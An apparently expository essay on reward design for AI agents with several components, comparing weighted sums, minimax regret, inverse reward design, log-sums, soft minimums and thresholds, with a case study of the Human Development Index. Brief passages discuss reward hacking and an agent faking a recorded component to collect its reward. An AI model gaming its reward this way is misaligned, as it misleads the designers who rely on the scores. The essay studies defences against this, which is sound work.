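Tomasik's first answer is that the problem disappears when the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose we value only a certain kind of brain activity, know how much of it a human has, and are unsure how much elephants have. It is then correct to measure value in units of that activity and take the average. A designer can often do the same with dollars. If a unit of A is worth a dollars and a unit of B is worth b dollars, the correct weights are the averages of a and b. If a is known to be 1 and b is either 0.1 or 10, effort should go to B, but if b is known to be 1 and a is either 10 or 0.1, it should go to A. The ratio k has the same distribution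 in both cases, so beliefs about k alone don't determine the weights.

Tomasik thinks there is no correct weighting when people are unsure what matters. Each moral view has its own utility function, and multiplying that function by 1,000 doesn't change the choices the view recommends. It does change the average across views, however, and Tomasik sees no correct multiplier. He treats this as a form of the old problem of comparing utility between people. This complicates reward design, because no fact about the components would settle a disagreement about what they are worth.

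One convention is the zero-one rule, which rescales each view so that its best outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0. In the 10-unit example, if producing nothing scores 0, the rule divides the value by 10 when k is 0.1 and by 100 when k is 10. Every split averages 0.55, so the rule doesn't favour any of them. It also gives a tie in Tomasik's elephant case. He doesn't trust the rule in general because someone unsure whether only their own welfare matters or all animals' welfare does would probably have to act selfishly. Their own welfare is much easier to raise towards its maximum. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which each view has a faction and the factions bargain over resources. In the 10-unit example, two equal factions would each get five units of effort and spend them on their own component.

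### Cautious rules on the same numbers

A designer can also respond to an uncertain k with worst-case planning instead of averaging, choosing the split that does best under the least favourable k. In units of A, the least favourable value is always 0.1, so the agent maximises x + 0.1y and puts everything into A. In units of B, the least favourable value is always 10, so the agent maximises x/10 + y and puts everything into B. Worst-case planning therefore doesn't by itself produce a balanced split. It favours whichever component serves as the unit, because that component's value is fixed by definition.

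*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses a different criterion, minimax regret, for agents whose reward function is only partly known. A policy's regret under a given reward is the value of the best policy for that reward minus the value of the policy chosen. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret, over all the rewards that are still possible, is smallest. Regan and Boutilier consider it less conservative than worst-case planning, because it penalises a policy for doing badly under some reward only if another policy would have done better. Whichever reward turns out to be correct, no other policy would have done better than the chosen one by more than this largest regret.

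In units of A, the calculation for the 10-unit example runs as follows. If k is 0.1, the best split is worth 10 and the chosen one 10 − 0.9y, so the regret is 0.9y. If k is 10, the best split is worth 100 and the chosen one 10 + 9y, so the regret is 9(10 − y). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

0.9y = 9(10 − y), so y = 100/11 ≈ 9.1

B gets 10/11 of the effort, and the regret is at most about 8.2. If we measure in units of B instead, B gets 1/11. Minimax regret avoids putting all the effort into one component, but the split still depends heavily on the choice of unit.

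Measuring regret as a share of the best attainable value removes the dependence. The agent then loses 0.9y out of 10 when k is 0.1, a share of 0.09y, and 9(10 − y) out of 100 when k is 10, a share of 0.09(10 − y). The shares are equal at y = 5, so an even split loses 45% in either case, while each corner risks losing 90%. Using B as the unit divides both the loss and the best attainable value by k, so the shares stay the same.

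| Rule | Share of effort for B, in units of A | Share of effort for B, in units of B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | 100% | 0% |
| Best worst case | 0% | 100% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 91% | 9% |
| Smallest maximum regret, as a share of the best attainable | 50% | 50% |

The last rule gives a reason for balance even when the true value is linear, with no diminishing returns. Its guarantee also holds when the designer knows very little, because an even split of the budget achieves at least half of the best attainable value however far apart the possible values of k are. With n components, it achieves at least 1/n. The even split protects against a bad result but doesn't raise the average. Under the zero-one rule, every split achieved 55% on average. The even split achieves 55% in both cases, while spending the whole budget on one component achieves 10% in one case and 100% in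 the other.

The split this rule gives still depends on what the designer knows about k. If the designer can raise the lower value of k from 0.1 to 0.5, B's share rises to 64% and the largest loss falls to 32%. If k is either 2 or 20, putting all ten units into B is best in both cases, and the rule gives that split. Uncertainty about k supports a balanced split only when the possible values lie on both sides of 1.

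### From unknown weights to max-min

Worst-case planning can also lead to balance if the designer describes the unknown weights differently. Suppose the true value is w₁A + w₂B, and the designer knows only that neither weight is negative and that they add up to 1. This sum is never lower than the smaller of A and B, and it equals the smaller one when that component has all the weight. Planning for the worst case therefore means maximizing the smaller of A and B, which is max-min. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls the general version worst-case scalarization, which evaluates a policy by its lowest value over all linear combinations of the components.

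A designer who doesn't know the weights and wants to be safe therefore has a reason to adopt a conjunctive rule, even though the true value is a weighted sum. But requiring the weights to add up to 1 is also a choice of unit. Value is then measured against a bundle of one recorded unit of A and one of B, which is worth 1 whatever k is, so neither component looks safe on its own. What the bundle contains depends on how the components are recorded, so the unit factor matters again under max-min.

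If the designer can narrow the range of weights, the rule moves back towards the sum. Suppose the weight on B lies somewhere between 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d. The worst case is then

(A + B)/2 − d·|A − B|

This is the ordinary average minus a penalty for the gap between the components. With d = 0 it is the equally weighted sum, and with d = 0.5 it is max-min. The agent from the earlier example can produce 10 units of A, 10 of B, or 4 of each. Either extreme scores 5 − 10d and the compromise scores 4. No fixed weights could select the compromise, but it wins under moderate uncertainty, once d exceeds 0.1 and the range of possible weights extends below 0.4 and above 0.6.

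With the flat trade-off of the 10-unit example, worst-case planning leads to an even split whenever equal weighting lies strictly inside the range, even if the range is only 0.49 to 0.51. The even split is worth 5 whatever the weights are, while a corner could be worth as little as 4.9. If the whole range lies on one side of equal weighting, such as 0.6 to 0.8, worst-case planning leads back to the corner. Slightly revising the designer's beliefs can therefore still change behaviour a lot.

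Armstrong argued against taking such minimums in a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). If a designer has a good reason to expect a minimum to work better than an average, they can build that reason into the average, for example as a steep penalty for losing something essential. The average can then weigh that danger against other gains, which a minimum can't do. In one of Armstrong's examples, a necessary variable has already fallen below zero. An agent that maximises the minimum would give up any amount of value in the other variables, as long as they stayed just above zero, for a tiny chance of bringing the fallen one back up.

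A commenter defended the minimum with the example of a vehicle crossing a minefield. The driver can't predict where the mines are, but should plan for the worst placement because an opponent laid them to hit the vehicle. This defence doesn't carry over directly to unknown weights, because nobody chooses the exchange rate between safety and speed to harm the designer. A practical argument remains, which Armstrong partly concedes. People may be bad at writing down all the penalties that a good average needs, so a minimum might be safer in practice.

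### Planning cautiously over possible rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built an agent that plans for the worst case over a set of possible weights. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interprets it in the light of the environments the designer had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those environments. In symbols, the probability of writing the weights w̃ when the true weights are w* is proportional to

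exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment)

where a higher β means a more reliable designer. Working backwards from the weights the designer wrote gives a probability for every possible set of true weights.

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot has to reach a target. The designer's maps contain dirt and grass, and the reward favours short routes and dirt over grass. The robot then has to cross a map where 5% of the squares are lava, which the designer never considered. No weight on lava would have changed the robot's behaviour in training, so the method leaves this weight almost unconstrained. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through the lava, while one that samples many possible weights and plans for the worst of them goes around it. In a second test, two sensors that always agreed in training give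 conflicting readings, and the cautious robot heads for the target on which both agree.

The robots avoided these failures reliably when each type of terrain had its own indicator. They also hit lava less often than the literal robot when they had only raw 50-dimensional observations. The task was much harder for both when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

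The worst-case weights can be chosen once for the whole route or separately for each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that choosing them separately was substantially more robust, and they suspect this is because they used a limited sample of weights. A single sampled set has to contain the worst case for every type of terrain if it is used for the whole route, whereas different sets can supply the worst case for different terrain if the choice is made at each step.

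Worst-case planning of this kind also needs a baseline because, like the product of two scores, it can rank options differently when the zero point changes. Suppose option 1 yields 6 units of A and 2 of B, option 2 yields 3 of each, and the weights on A and B are either 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse. Option 1 is worth 5.2 or 2.8 and option 2 is worth 3 in both cases, so option 2 has the better worst case. If we instead measure everything relative to option 1, then option 1 is worth 0 in both cases, while option 2 has 3 fewer units of A and 1 more of B, which is worth −2.2 or +0.2. Option 1 now has the better worst case. The baseline is always worth zero, so the agent leaves it only for an option that is better under every possible set of weights.

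Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a baseline to compare each route with. If the baseline is the starting position, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If it is the average experience from training, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have met in training. They also tried adjusting for the total reward available across all routes. They found that the training average worked best, probably because the training and test maps were similar, and expected the right choice to vary between situations.

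Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the baseline from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that people consider acceptable. They consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the designer's reward on the situations that the reference policy visits. Each of these rewards has the same mean and the same spread under the reference policy, which supplies both a zero point and a unit. Planning for the worst of them amounts to maximising

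r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(D − P²)

where P is the policy's average score on the designer's reward, standardised under the reference policy, and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. At r = 1 the agent simply maximises the designer's reward. The lower r is, the more it has to gain from a departure before the departure is worthwhile. The formula gives a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy if the true reward is in the set and the agent stays within situations that the reference policy visits. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalised departures from the reference while trusting a single reward. A further version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known components with unknown weights, which narrows the set of rewards the agent has to guard against.

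Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapted inverse reward design to two rewards that conflict. Their method simulates how an agent would behave under each reward, mixes the two kinds of behaviour in varying proportions, and looks for rewards that would explain each mixture. This makes the result depend less on the scale of each reward. In one test, a simulated cook could turn flour into dough, and dough into either toast or cake. One reward gave 1 for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. The desired behaviour was to make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop. Of the seven methods compared, the new one and a variant of it were the least likely to let the toast reward override the cake reward, though agents using them sometimes did nothing. The method's guarantee is modest, because an agent that follows one of the inferred rewards may do as badly as one that follows the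 worse of the two original rewards.

All these methods sacrifice some potential reward for caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. Regan and Boutilier developed a way to choose such questions. Their system asks whether a particular reward is above or below some number, concentrates on the rewards that contribute most to the largest regret, and stops when that regret is small enough. The person only has to answer yes or no, and most of the reward function can remain vague. For the designer who thinks k is either 0.1 or 10, asking whether a unit of B is worth more than a unit of A would reduce the regret to zero.

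## How do concave and conjunctive rules respond to a scaling error?

Many concave and conjunctive rules belong to one family, so a single formula shows how each responds to an error in the unit factor m. In the 10-unit example, the agent maximises

(xᵖ + (m·y)ᵖ) / p

where the designer chooses the exponent p. With p = 1 this is an equally weighted sum of the recorded scores, and with p = ½ it ranks options by the sum of their square roots. Any p below 1 gives diminishing returns, and returns diminish faster the lower p is. Dividing by p matters only when p is negative. In that case xᵖ falls as x rises, and dividing by a negative number makes higher scores better again.

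The log-sum and max-min are limits of the family. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but subtracting 1 from each xᵖ doesn't change the ranking, and (xᵖ − 1)/p approaches the logarithm of x as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the smaller score dominates the total and the rule approaches max-min. At p = −10, for example, a score of 2 contributes about 58 times as much to the total as a score of 3.

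At the best split, the agent can't gain by moving a little effort from one component to the other. A little more effort on A raises the total at the rate xᵖ⁻¹, and a little more on B raises it at the rate mᵖ·yᵖ⁻¹. Setting the two rates equal and collecting x and y on one side gives

(y/x)¹⁻ᵖ = mᵖ

Taking the root of both sides gives the effort ratio:

y/x = mˢ, where s = p/(1 − p)

The exponent s measures sensitivity, because a 1% error in m changes the effort ratio by about s%. If m is 1, every rule with p below 1 splits the effort evenly. The table shows what happens if the logged value of B is ten times the true value.

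| Rule | p | s | y/x when m = 10 | Effort for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | no limit | corner | 0 and 10 |
| Square-root sum | ½ | 1 | 10 | 0.9 and 9.1 |
| Log-sum or product | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Sum of reciprocals, minimised | −1 | −½ | 0.32 | 7.6 and 2.4 |
| Max-min | minus infinity | −1 | 1/10 | 9.1 and 0.9 |

Max-min overcorrects because it leads the agent to equalise the recorded scores, so that x = m·y. If B is overstated tenfold, it gets only a tenth as much effort as A. The square-root sum and max-min both move 4.1 units of effort away from the even split, in opposite directions. Only the log-sum, or equivalently the product, is unaffected by the units. A designer who adopts max-min as protection against unknown weights therefore still has to get the units right.

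The overcorrection gets worse with more components, because each component's share of the effort is proportional to its unit factor raised to the power s. If there are ten components and the log records one of them at a tenth of its true value, max-min gives that component 53% of the effort and the square-root sum gives it 1%, while the log-sum still gives it 10%.

These figures assume a linear trade-off between A and B. If the best outcomes satisfy x² + y² = 100, s becomes p/(2 − p). A tenfold error then leads to an effort ratio of 10 under the weighted sum, 2.2 under the square-root sum, 1 under the log-sum and 1/10 under max-min. The curve reduces the error's effect under the weighted sum and the square-root sum but not under max-min, which is now as sensitive as the weighted sum.

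Economists use the same family to describe production and consumer demand, and they label its members by their elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p). This is the percentage by which the ratio of two goods that a buyer chooses changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Inflating B's unit factor acts like a price cut, because each unit of effort now produces more recorded B. Suppose the factor is inflated tenfold, so that each recorded unit of B takes a tenth of the effort. With an elasticity of 2, as for the square-root sum, the ratio of recorded B to recorded A rises a hundredfold, and the ratio of effort on B to effort on A rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 1, the recorded ratio rises tenfold and the effort ratio doesn't change. With an elasticity of 0, which is max-min, the recorded ratio doesn't change and the effort ratio falls to a tenth of its previous value.

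In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh use this family of rules, including the worst-case rule, to combine several objectives for language models. A non-linear rule normally requires retraining whenever its parameters change, so their method breaks the problem into a series of weighted sums, which take less computation to solve. For people who can't settle on one rule, they also build a portfolio of policies that stays close to optimal across a wide range of rules.

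### Why a product ignores the units

Changing a component's units doesn't change how the product ranks options, whatever the shape of the trade-off. Since log(m·y) = log m + log y, an error in m adds the same constant to every option's log-sum, so their order stays the same.

John Nash made this property a requirement in a 1950 theory of bargaining. Two people want to agree on how to share the gains from cooperating, but each person's utility function has an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero, so nobody can compare the two directly. Nash looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

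- Changing the unit or zero of either person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- No available alternative is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- People in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing options that the rule would not have chosen doesn't change the agreement.

Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. It measures each person's gain from the disagreement point, which is what that person gets if the talks fail, and picks the option with the largest product of gains. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* explains that a plain sum won't work here because people could manipulate the outcome just by rescaling the utility functions they declare. Max-min also fails the first condition.

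The same work describes another way to remove the units, by applying the zero-one rule to each utility function and adding the results. This violates the fourth condition. For example, an agent can do nothing, which scores 0 on both components, choose option P, which scores 10 and 4, or choose Q, which scores 7 and 8. After rescaling, P totals 1.5 and Q totals 1.7, so Q wins. If the agent also has option R, which scores 0 and 20, the top of the second component's scale rises from 8 to 20, so P totals 1.2, Q 1.1 and R 1. P now wins, although the only change was the addition of an option that the agent doesn't choose. The product ranks Q above P in both cases, by 56 to 40.

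Tofallis (2014), in *Add or Multiply?*, warns about the same problem in ranking options on several criteria. Different ways of normalising the data before adding lead to markedly different rankings, while multiplying makes normalisation unnecessary. GDPO, which normalises each component within a group of answers, has the same weakness as adding normalised data.

A designer can still set priorities under a product, but not by multiplying a score. Tripling every safety score has no effect, for the same reason that a unit error has none. The weight has to go outside the logarithm:

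log x + w·log(m·y)

In the 10-unit example this leads to y/x = w, so a weight of 3 gives B three quarters of the effort whatever m is. The weight sets a share of the effort rather than an exchange rate. If a designer knows that a unit of B is worth three units of A, maximising the true value requires putting all the effort into B, but entering 3 as w puts only three quarters of it there.

### The zero point still matters

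The log-sum avoids the problem of units but is still sensitive to the zero point. Suppose m is 1 and every score for B is recorded as 5 higher than it is. The agent then maximises log x + log(y + 5), which is highest when x = y + 5. The split moves from 5 and 5 to 7.5 and 2.5, and with an offset of 10 or more, B gets nothing.

Every rule in the family with p below 1 makes the same shift, because each balances the two recorded scores when m is 1. The weighted sum is immune to errors in the zero point and the product to errors in the unit, but no rule in the family is immune to both. A learned reward model's zero point has no meaning, so switching from a weighted sum to a log-sum replaces an unknown unit with an unknown zero point. Nash's theory avoids this problem because the disagreement point supplies a zero for each person. A reward designer has to find an equivalent, such as the score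 of a reference answer, which Wang and colleagues use to anchor their log-sigmoid reward.

Scores at or below zero cause further problems. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single zero gives an option the worst possible total, however good its other scores are. Penalties are negative, so they have no logarithm, and multiplying two of them gives a positive number. An option that scores −3 and −4 has a product of 12 and would beat one that scores 2 and 5, whose product is 10.

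People usually fix this by adding a small number. The UN does so when it combines measures of human development by multiplication, according to its *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* and companion notes. It adds one year to every schooling figure before calculating how unequal schooling is, and it records a parliament without women as 0.1% female. A figure of 0.01% would have made that factor ten times smaller, so choosing the small number also means choosing a zero point.

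In reward functions, the usual patch is log(1 + score). It gives a score of zero a value of zero, but it also brings back the unit factor. The agent in the 10-unit example now maximises log(1 + x) + log(1 + m·y). Extra effort on A is worth 1/(1 + x) and extra effort on B is worth m/(1 + m·y), and setting the two equal gives

y = (11 − 1/m)/2

When m is 1, B gets 5 units as before. When m is 1/10, B gets half a unit, and when m is below 1/11, it gets nothing. Errors that push m above 1 do little harm, because B never gets more than 5.5 units. For example, if the log records A in hours and B in minutes, m is 60 and the split is almost even, but if the units are swapped, m is 1/60 and the agent ignores B.

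Diminishing returns therefore prevent corner solutions only if a component's marginal value grows without limit as its score approaches zero, as it does for the square root or logarithm of a score that is zero at no output. The slope of log(1 + score) at zero is only 1, so a small enough m can make B not worth starting. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the slope falls only from 1 to ½, and the rule behaves much like a weighted sum. Even an unlimited slope may not help in practice. With p = 0.9, s is 9, so a tenfold understatement of B leaves it with a billionth of the effort that goes to A.

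### Soft minimums and saturating functions

A soft minimum is a smooth version of max-min. One common form is

−(1/t)·log(exp(−t·x) + exp(−t·m·y))

where t sets how strict the rule is. When t is large, only the worse component matters. When t is close to zero, both count about equally and the rule behaves like an equally weighted sum. In between, improving the better component still earns a little credit. With scores of 2 and 5 and t = 1, for example, the lower score gets 95% of the weight and the higher one 5%, while a strict minimum gives the higher one nothing.

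The best split under a soft minimum satisfies

m·y = x + (log m)/t

unless this would require a negative amount of effort, in which case the agent goes to a corner. The effect of a tenfold overstatement of B depends entirely on t. At t = 1, A gets 8.9 units of effort and B gets 1.1, nearly as under max-min. At t = 0.1 they get 7 and 3. At t = 0.01 the agent puts everything into B, as under the weighted sum. Some value of t in between happens to give an even split, but finding it requires knowing m.

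The setting t also has its own units. Multiplying both components by 10 has the same effect on the split as multiplying t by 10, so a soft minimum tuned on scores from 0 to 1 becomes almost a strict minimum on scores from 0 to 100. The power family doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every component by the same number never changes its ranking. Adding the same number to every component, however, leaves the soft minimum's ranking unchanged. This helps when the components share an unknown zero point, but not when each has its own.

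A saturating function levels off as the score rises. For example, score/(1 + score) is ½ at a score of 1, about 0.91 at a score of 10, and never reaches 1. The table compares how much effort B gets in the 10-unit example when a designer transforms each component with this function or with log(1 + score), then adds the results.

| m | Effort for B with log(1 + score) | Effort for B with score/(1 + score) |
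|---|---|---|
| 1/121 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/60 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 1/10 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 5.49 | 1.2 |

Under the saturating function, a scaling error in either direction can leave B with too little effort. If B's logged values are too high, its score approaches the ceiling after little effort and the agent shifts to A, much as it would under max-min. If they are slightly too low, B gets more effort than A because it is further from the ceiling. If they are far too low, even ten units of effort barely raise B's score, and the agent gives up on it.

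The ceiling provides a guarantee that the log-sum lacks. Suppose each of n components contributes between 0 and 1 to the total. Any n − 1 of them contribute at most n − 1 together, so if the total is T, the remaining one contributes at least T − (n − 1). With two components, a total of 1.7 guarantees at least 0.7 from each. With ten components, a total of 9.5 guarantees at least 0.5 from each, but a total of 8.9 guarantees nothing, because one component could be at zero. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the total is near its maximum, and it gets harder to reach as the designer adds components.

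A cap also limits the damage from a single inflated component. If an agent pushes one recorded score to a million, it gains at most 1 under the cap, whereas in an uncapped sum that score would outweigh everything else. Under a log-sum it would add about 14, which is still enough to outweigh large losses elsewhere. But the cap applies to recorded scores, so an agent that fakes a component can still collect its full contribution. The designer also has to choose each component's maximum contribution, and the ratio between these maximums determines how much having all of A is worth relative to having all of B.

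### The price of ignoring units

A rule that ignores m also ignores correct information about value. Suppose that a unit of B is truly worth 10 units of A, so the agent does best by putting all its effort into B, for a true value of 100. The designer may have scaled B correctly, with m = 10, or inverted the conversion, with m = 1/10. The table shows the true value achieved under each rule as a share of the best attainable value.

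| Rule | Correct scale, m = 10 | Inverted scale, m = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100% | 10% |
| Square-root sum | 92% | 18% |
| Log-sum or product | 55% | 55% |
| Max-min | 18% | 92% |

The log-sum splits the effort evenly in both cases, so it still guarantees 55%. All four rules average 55% if the two cases are equally likely, but the weighted sum has the highest average if the correct scale is even slightly more likely than the inverted one.

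Max-min does worst when the scores correctly reflect what the components are worth. It equalises the value from A and B, so it spends most of the effort on the less productive component. This may be right for someone who needs both, but it loses a lot of value for someone who wants the largest total.

The loss is much smaller if the true value has diminishing returns. If the true value is √x + √(10y), the best split gives B ten times as much effort as A and is worth 10.5. An even split is worth 9.3, or 89% of the best. Putting everything into A, as a weighted sum with the wrong weight might do, is worth only 30% of the best. The case for a log-sum is therefore strongest where the designer is sure that both components matter and that neither can fully replace the other, but has little idea of their relative weights.

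*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes the same waste in bargaining. Alice and Bob have to divide some tokens, and Bob gains far more from them than Alice does. If the tokens are all they can trade, Nash's product still recommends an even split. Both would be better off if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice a fair share of their value in money. According to the essay, the mistake is leaving this payment out of the options, not using the product. The designer of a reward function doesn't have to compensate anyone, because the same person cares about both components. But the designer can capture the extra value only by knowing roughly how much one component is worth in terms of the other.

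### Hidden exchange rates in the Human Development Index

Every rule that rewards both components implies an exchange rate, whether or not the designer wrote one down. It is the number of recorded units of A that would make up for losing a small amount of recorded B, per unit of B. For the power family, with recorded scores a and b, the rate is

(a/b)¹⁻ᵖ

If an agent has 8 units of A and 2 of B, one unit of B is worth 1 unit of A under the equally weighted sum, 2 under the square-root sum and 4 under the log-sum. Under max-min, no amount of A makes up for any loss of B. A weighted sum has a single exchange rate that is visible in the formula, but a concave rule's rate changes with the amounts of A and B, and people may not notice what it is.

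A public dispute over the Human Development Index (HDI) shows how easily this happens. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses the index to rank countries by life expectancy, education and income. It scores each dimension as (actual − minimum)/(maximum − minimum), with income on a logarithmic scale. In 2010 UNDP replaced the ordinary average of the three scores with their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which ranks countries as the log-sum does. The UN note explains that with a geometric mean, the maximum values don't affect percentage comparisons between countries, but the minimum values do. UNDP therefore looked for "natural" zeros and chose 20 years for life expectancy, no schooling, and $163 a year for income, the lowest figure on record for any country.

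The change was meant to make the three dimensions imperfect substitutes. Rodriguez (2010), in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa*, defended it for UNDP with the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic. Such a country should put more emphasis on health than before, but under an ordinary average an extra year of life counts the same however bad health has become.

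Martin Ravallion, then a research director at the World Bank, calculated the exchange rates that the new formula implied. The method is easy to reproduce. If a country has a life expectancy of L years and an average income of Y dollars, losing a year of life lowers the product by about 1/(L − 20) of its value, and an extra dollar raises it by 1/(Y·ln(Y/163)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The income that makes up for one lost year is therefore about

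Y·ln(Y/163)/(L − 20)

At China's figures in the 2010 notes, an income of $7,263 and a life expectancy of 73.5 years, a year of life is valued at about $515. As a country's income approaches the $163 floor, the logarithm approaches zero, and so does the value of a year of life.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated the index's implied value of an extra year of life expectancy as $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while the highest income was only 460 times the lowest. By this measure, a policy that shortened lives in Zimbabwe by a year but raised average income by 52 cents a year would have advanced human development. Ravallion found that the index's switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.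 With an ordinary average and the same minimum and maximum values, a year would be worth about 10% of average income everywhere, or roughly $17 for a country at the minimum income.

This is the opposite of what UNDP wanted for countries with poor health. The rule gives the most credit for gains in whichever dimension is closest to its zero point. Zimbabwe's income was only just above its zero point, while its life expectancy was well above its zero point of 20 years, so the formula gave the most credit for gains in income.

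Rodriguez replied that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do with their lives, and is neither a utility function nor a measure of social welfare. On this view, the huge ratio shows only that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries, and the exchange rates should not be read as the value of anything. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that UNDP could not call the trade-offs irrelevant and also object to the old index for assuming perfect substitution, since substitution concerns trade-offs.

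Rodriguez's defence is partly convincing for an index that only describes countries, but the designer of a reward function can't rely on it, because an agent that maximises a formula acts on the formula's exchange rates whatever the designer meant them to represent. The agent would trade a year of life for 52 cents of income in Zimbabwe if it could.

The rankings would hardly have revealed the problem. Rodriguez reported that the new formula lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average score from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world's, and the 2010 notes describe only a moderate effect on countries' ranks. A designer who tests a new combination rule by checking that it ranks existing outputs sensibly could make the same mistake. The exchange rates matter once an agent starts looking for trades, so the designer needs to calculate them at several typical points, including some close to zero.

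Ravallion proposed an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty rather than a return to perfect substitution. The index adds up powers of the scores, so it resembles the members of the family with p between 0 and 1. Rodriguez objected that Ravallion had also dropped the logarithm of income without giving a reason based on values. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, later found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but the HDI produces more sensible rankings. Zambrano traced each fault to particular axioms behind the two methods and showed how to build an index without them.

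UNDP still uses the geometric mean but has changed some details, according to its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025). Income above $75,000 a year no longer raises a country's score, a cap that affected nine countries in 2023. The education component is now an ordinary average of adults' past schooling and children's expected schooling, because UNDP thinks one can reasonably make up for the other. For a country with an income of $200 and a life expectancy of 50, lowering the income floor from $163 to its current $100 would alone raise the implied value of a year of life from about $1.40 to $4.60.

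## What do thresholds and targets change?

The income cap in the Human Development Index is a threshold. A designer who can't say what one component is worth in terms of another could build a whole reward from thresholds, by stating how much of each component is enough. The economist Herbert Simon described this idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and named it satisficing a year later.

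The simplest threshold rule gives an outcome a score of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. If someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1. Simon gave two justifications for scoring them equally, even though any sensible seller prefers $25,000. First, offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. Second, if extra money soon stops mattering much, a score of 0 or 1 approximates its real value well enough. Under the second justification, a threshold is an extreme case of a concave rule.

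Simon extended the idea to choices with several components, such as comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. An option is satisfactory if every component reaches its own required level. This conjunctive rule needs no weights, and Simon thought people generally lack "a set of weights for comparing the components" of what they want. Simon's decision maker also stops at the first satisfactory option, lowers the levels when nothing qualifies and raises them when options qualify easily. A reward function can use the levels without the stopping rule or the adjustments, but training still optimizes for the highest possible reward.

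Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review the later research in *Satisficing* and conclude that optimising usually does better when the decision maker can list the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but satisficing can beat more complex strategies when they can't. A designer who is sure that k is either 0.1 or 10 can average over the two values. One who can't name a plausible range for k is closer to the case where satisficing can do better.

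### Caps, ordered thresholds and two-sided targets

Suppose the designer of the 10-unit example decides that 6 units of A and 4 of B are enough. The reward can use these levels in several ways. A capped sum stops counting each component at its level:

min(x, 6) + min(m·y, 4)

Thresholded lexicographic ordering ranks the components by priority and compares options on one component at a time, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the method formally and credits it to Gábor and colleagues. The agent first keeps only the actions with the highest capped value, min(threshold, expected total), on the first component. It then does the same with the remaining actions on the second component, and so on. In a common variant for safety, the safety component comes first and is the only one with a threshold. Once that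 threshold is met, the agent maximises task performance without a cap.

For example, an agent might have three options: the first yields 9 units of A and 3 of B, the second 6 of A and 5 of B, and the third 4 of A and 8 of B. If B is the safety component and its threshold is 4, the first option is ruled out. The other two tie on B because both meet the threshold, so the agent picks the second for its higher A. Without a threshold, the agent would pick the third, because A would matter only when two options had exactly the same B. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning methods for this stricter ordering and proved that they converge to the right policies.

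A two-sided target penalises overshooting as well as falling short:

−(x − 6)² − (m·y − 4)²

A target penalizes excess, whereas a cap only stops rewarding it. Targets therefore suit quantities such as answer length or room temperature, where both too little and too much are faults.

Each of these formulas contains m but not k. The table shows the effort B receives if the agent spends all ten units and the log records B correctly, ten times too low or ten times too high. The lexicographic agent puts B first, with a threshold of 4, and then maximises A.

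| m | Capped sum | Lexicographic, B first | Two-sided target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 4 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | anything from 0.4 to 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the units are ten times too fine, 0.4 units of B satisfy a requirement of "at least 4", and the lexicographic agent puts the other 9.6 into A. When they are ten times too coarse, the requirement cannot be met, and the agent puts all ten units into B. The capped sum looks safer only because A adds no reward beyond 6. If the designer had set A's level at 10, the cap would never have taken effect, and with m = 1/10 all ten units would have gone to A, as under a plain weighted sum.

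Thresholds replace an unknown weight with an unknown level. This can help because people can look at answers that score 4 for safety and judge whether they are safe enough, whereas a claim like "safety is worth 2.5 times as much as brevity" is hard to check. If the true value is linear, the loss in value is moderate. A split of 6 and 4 achieves 46% of the best attainable value when k is 10 and 64% when k is 0.1.

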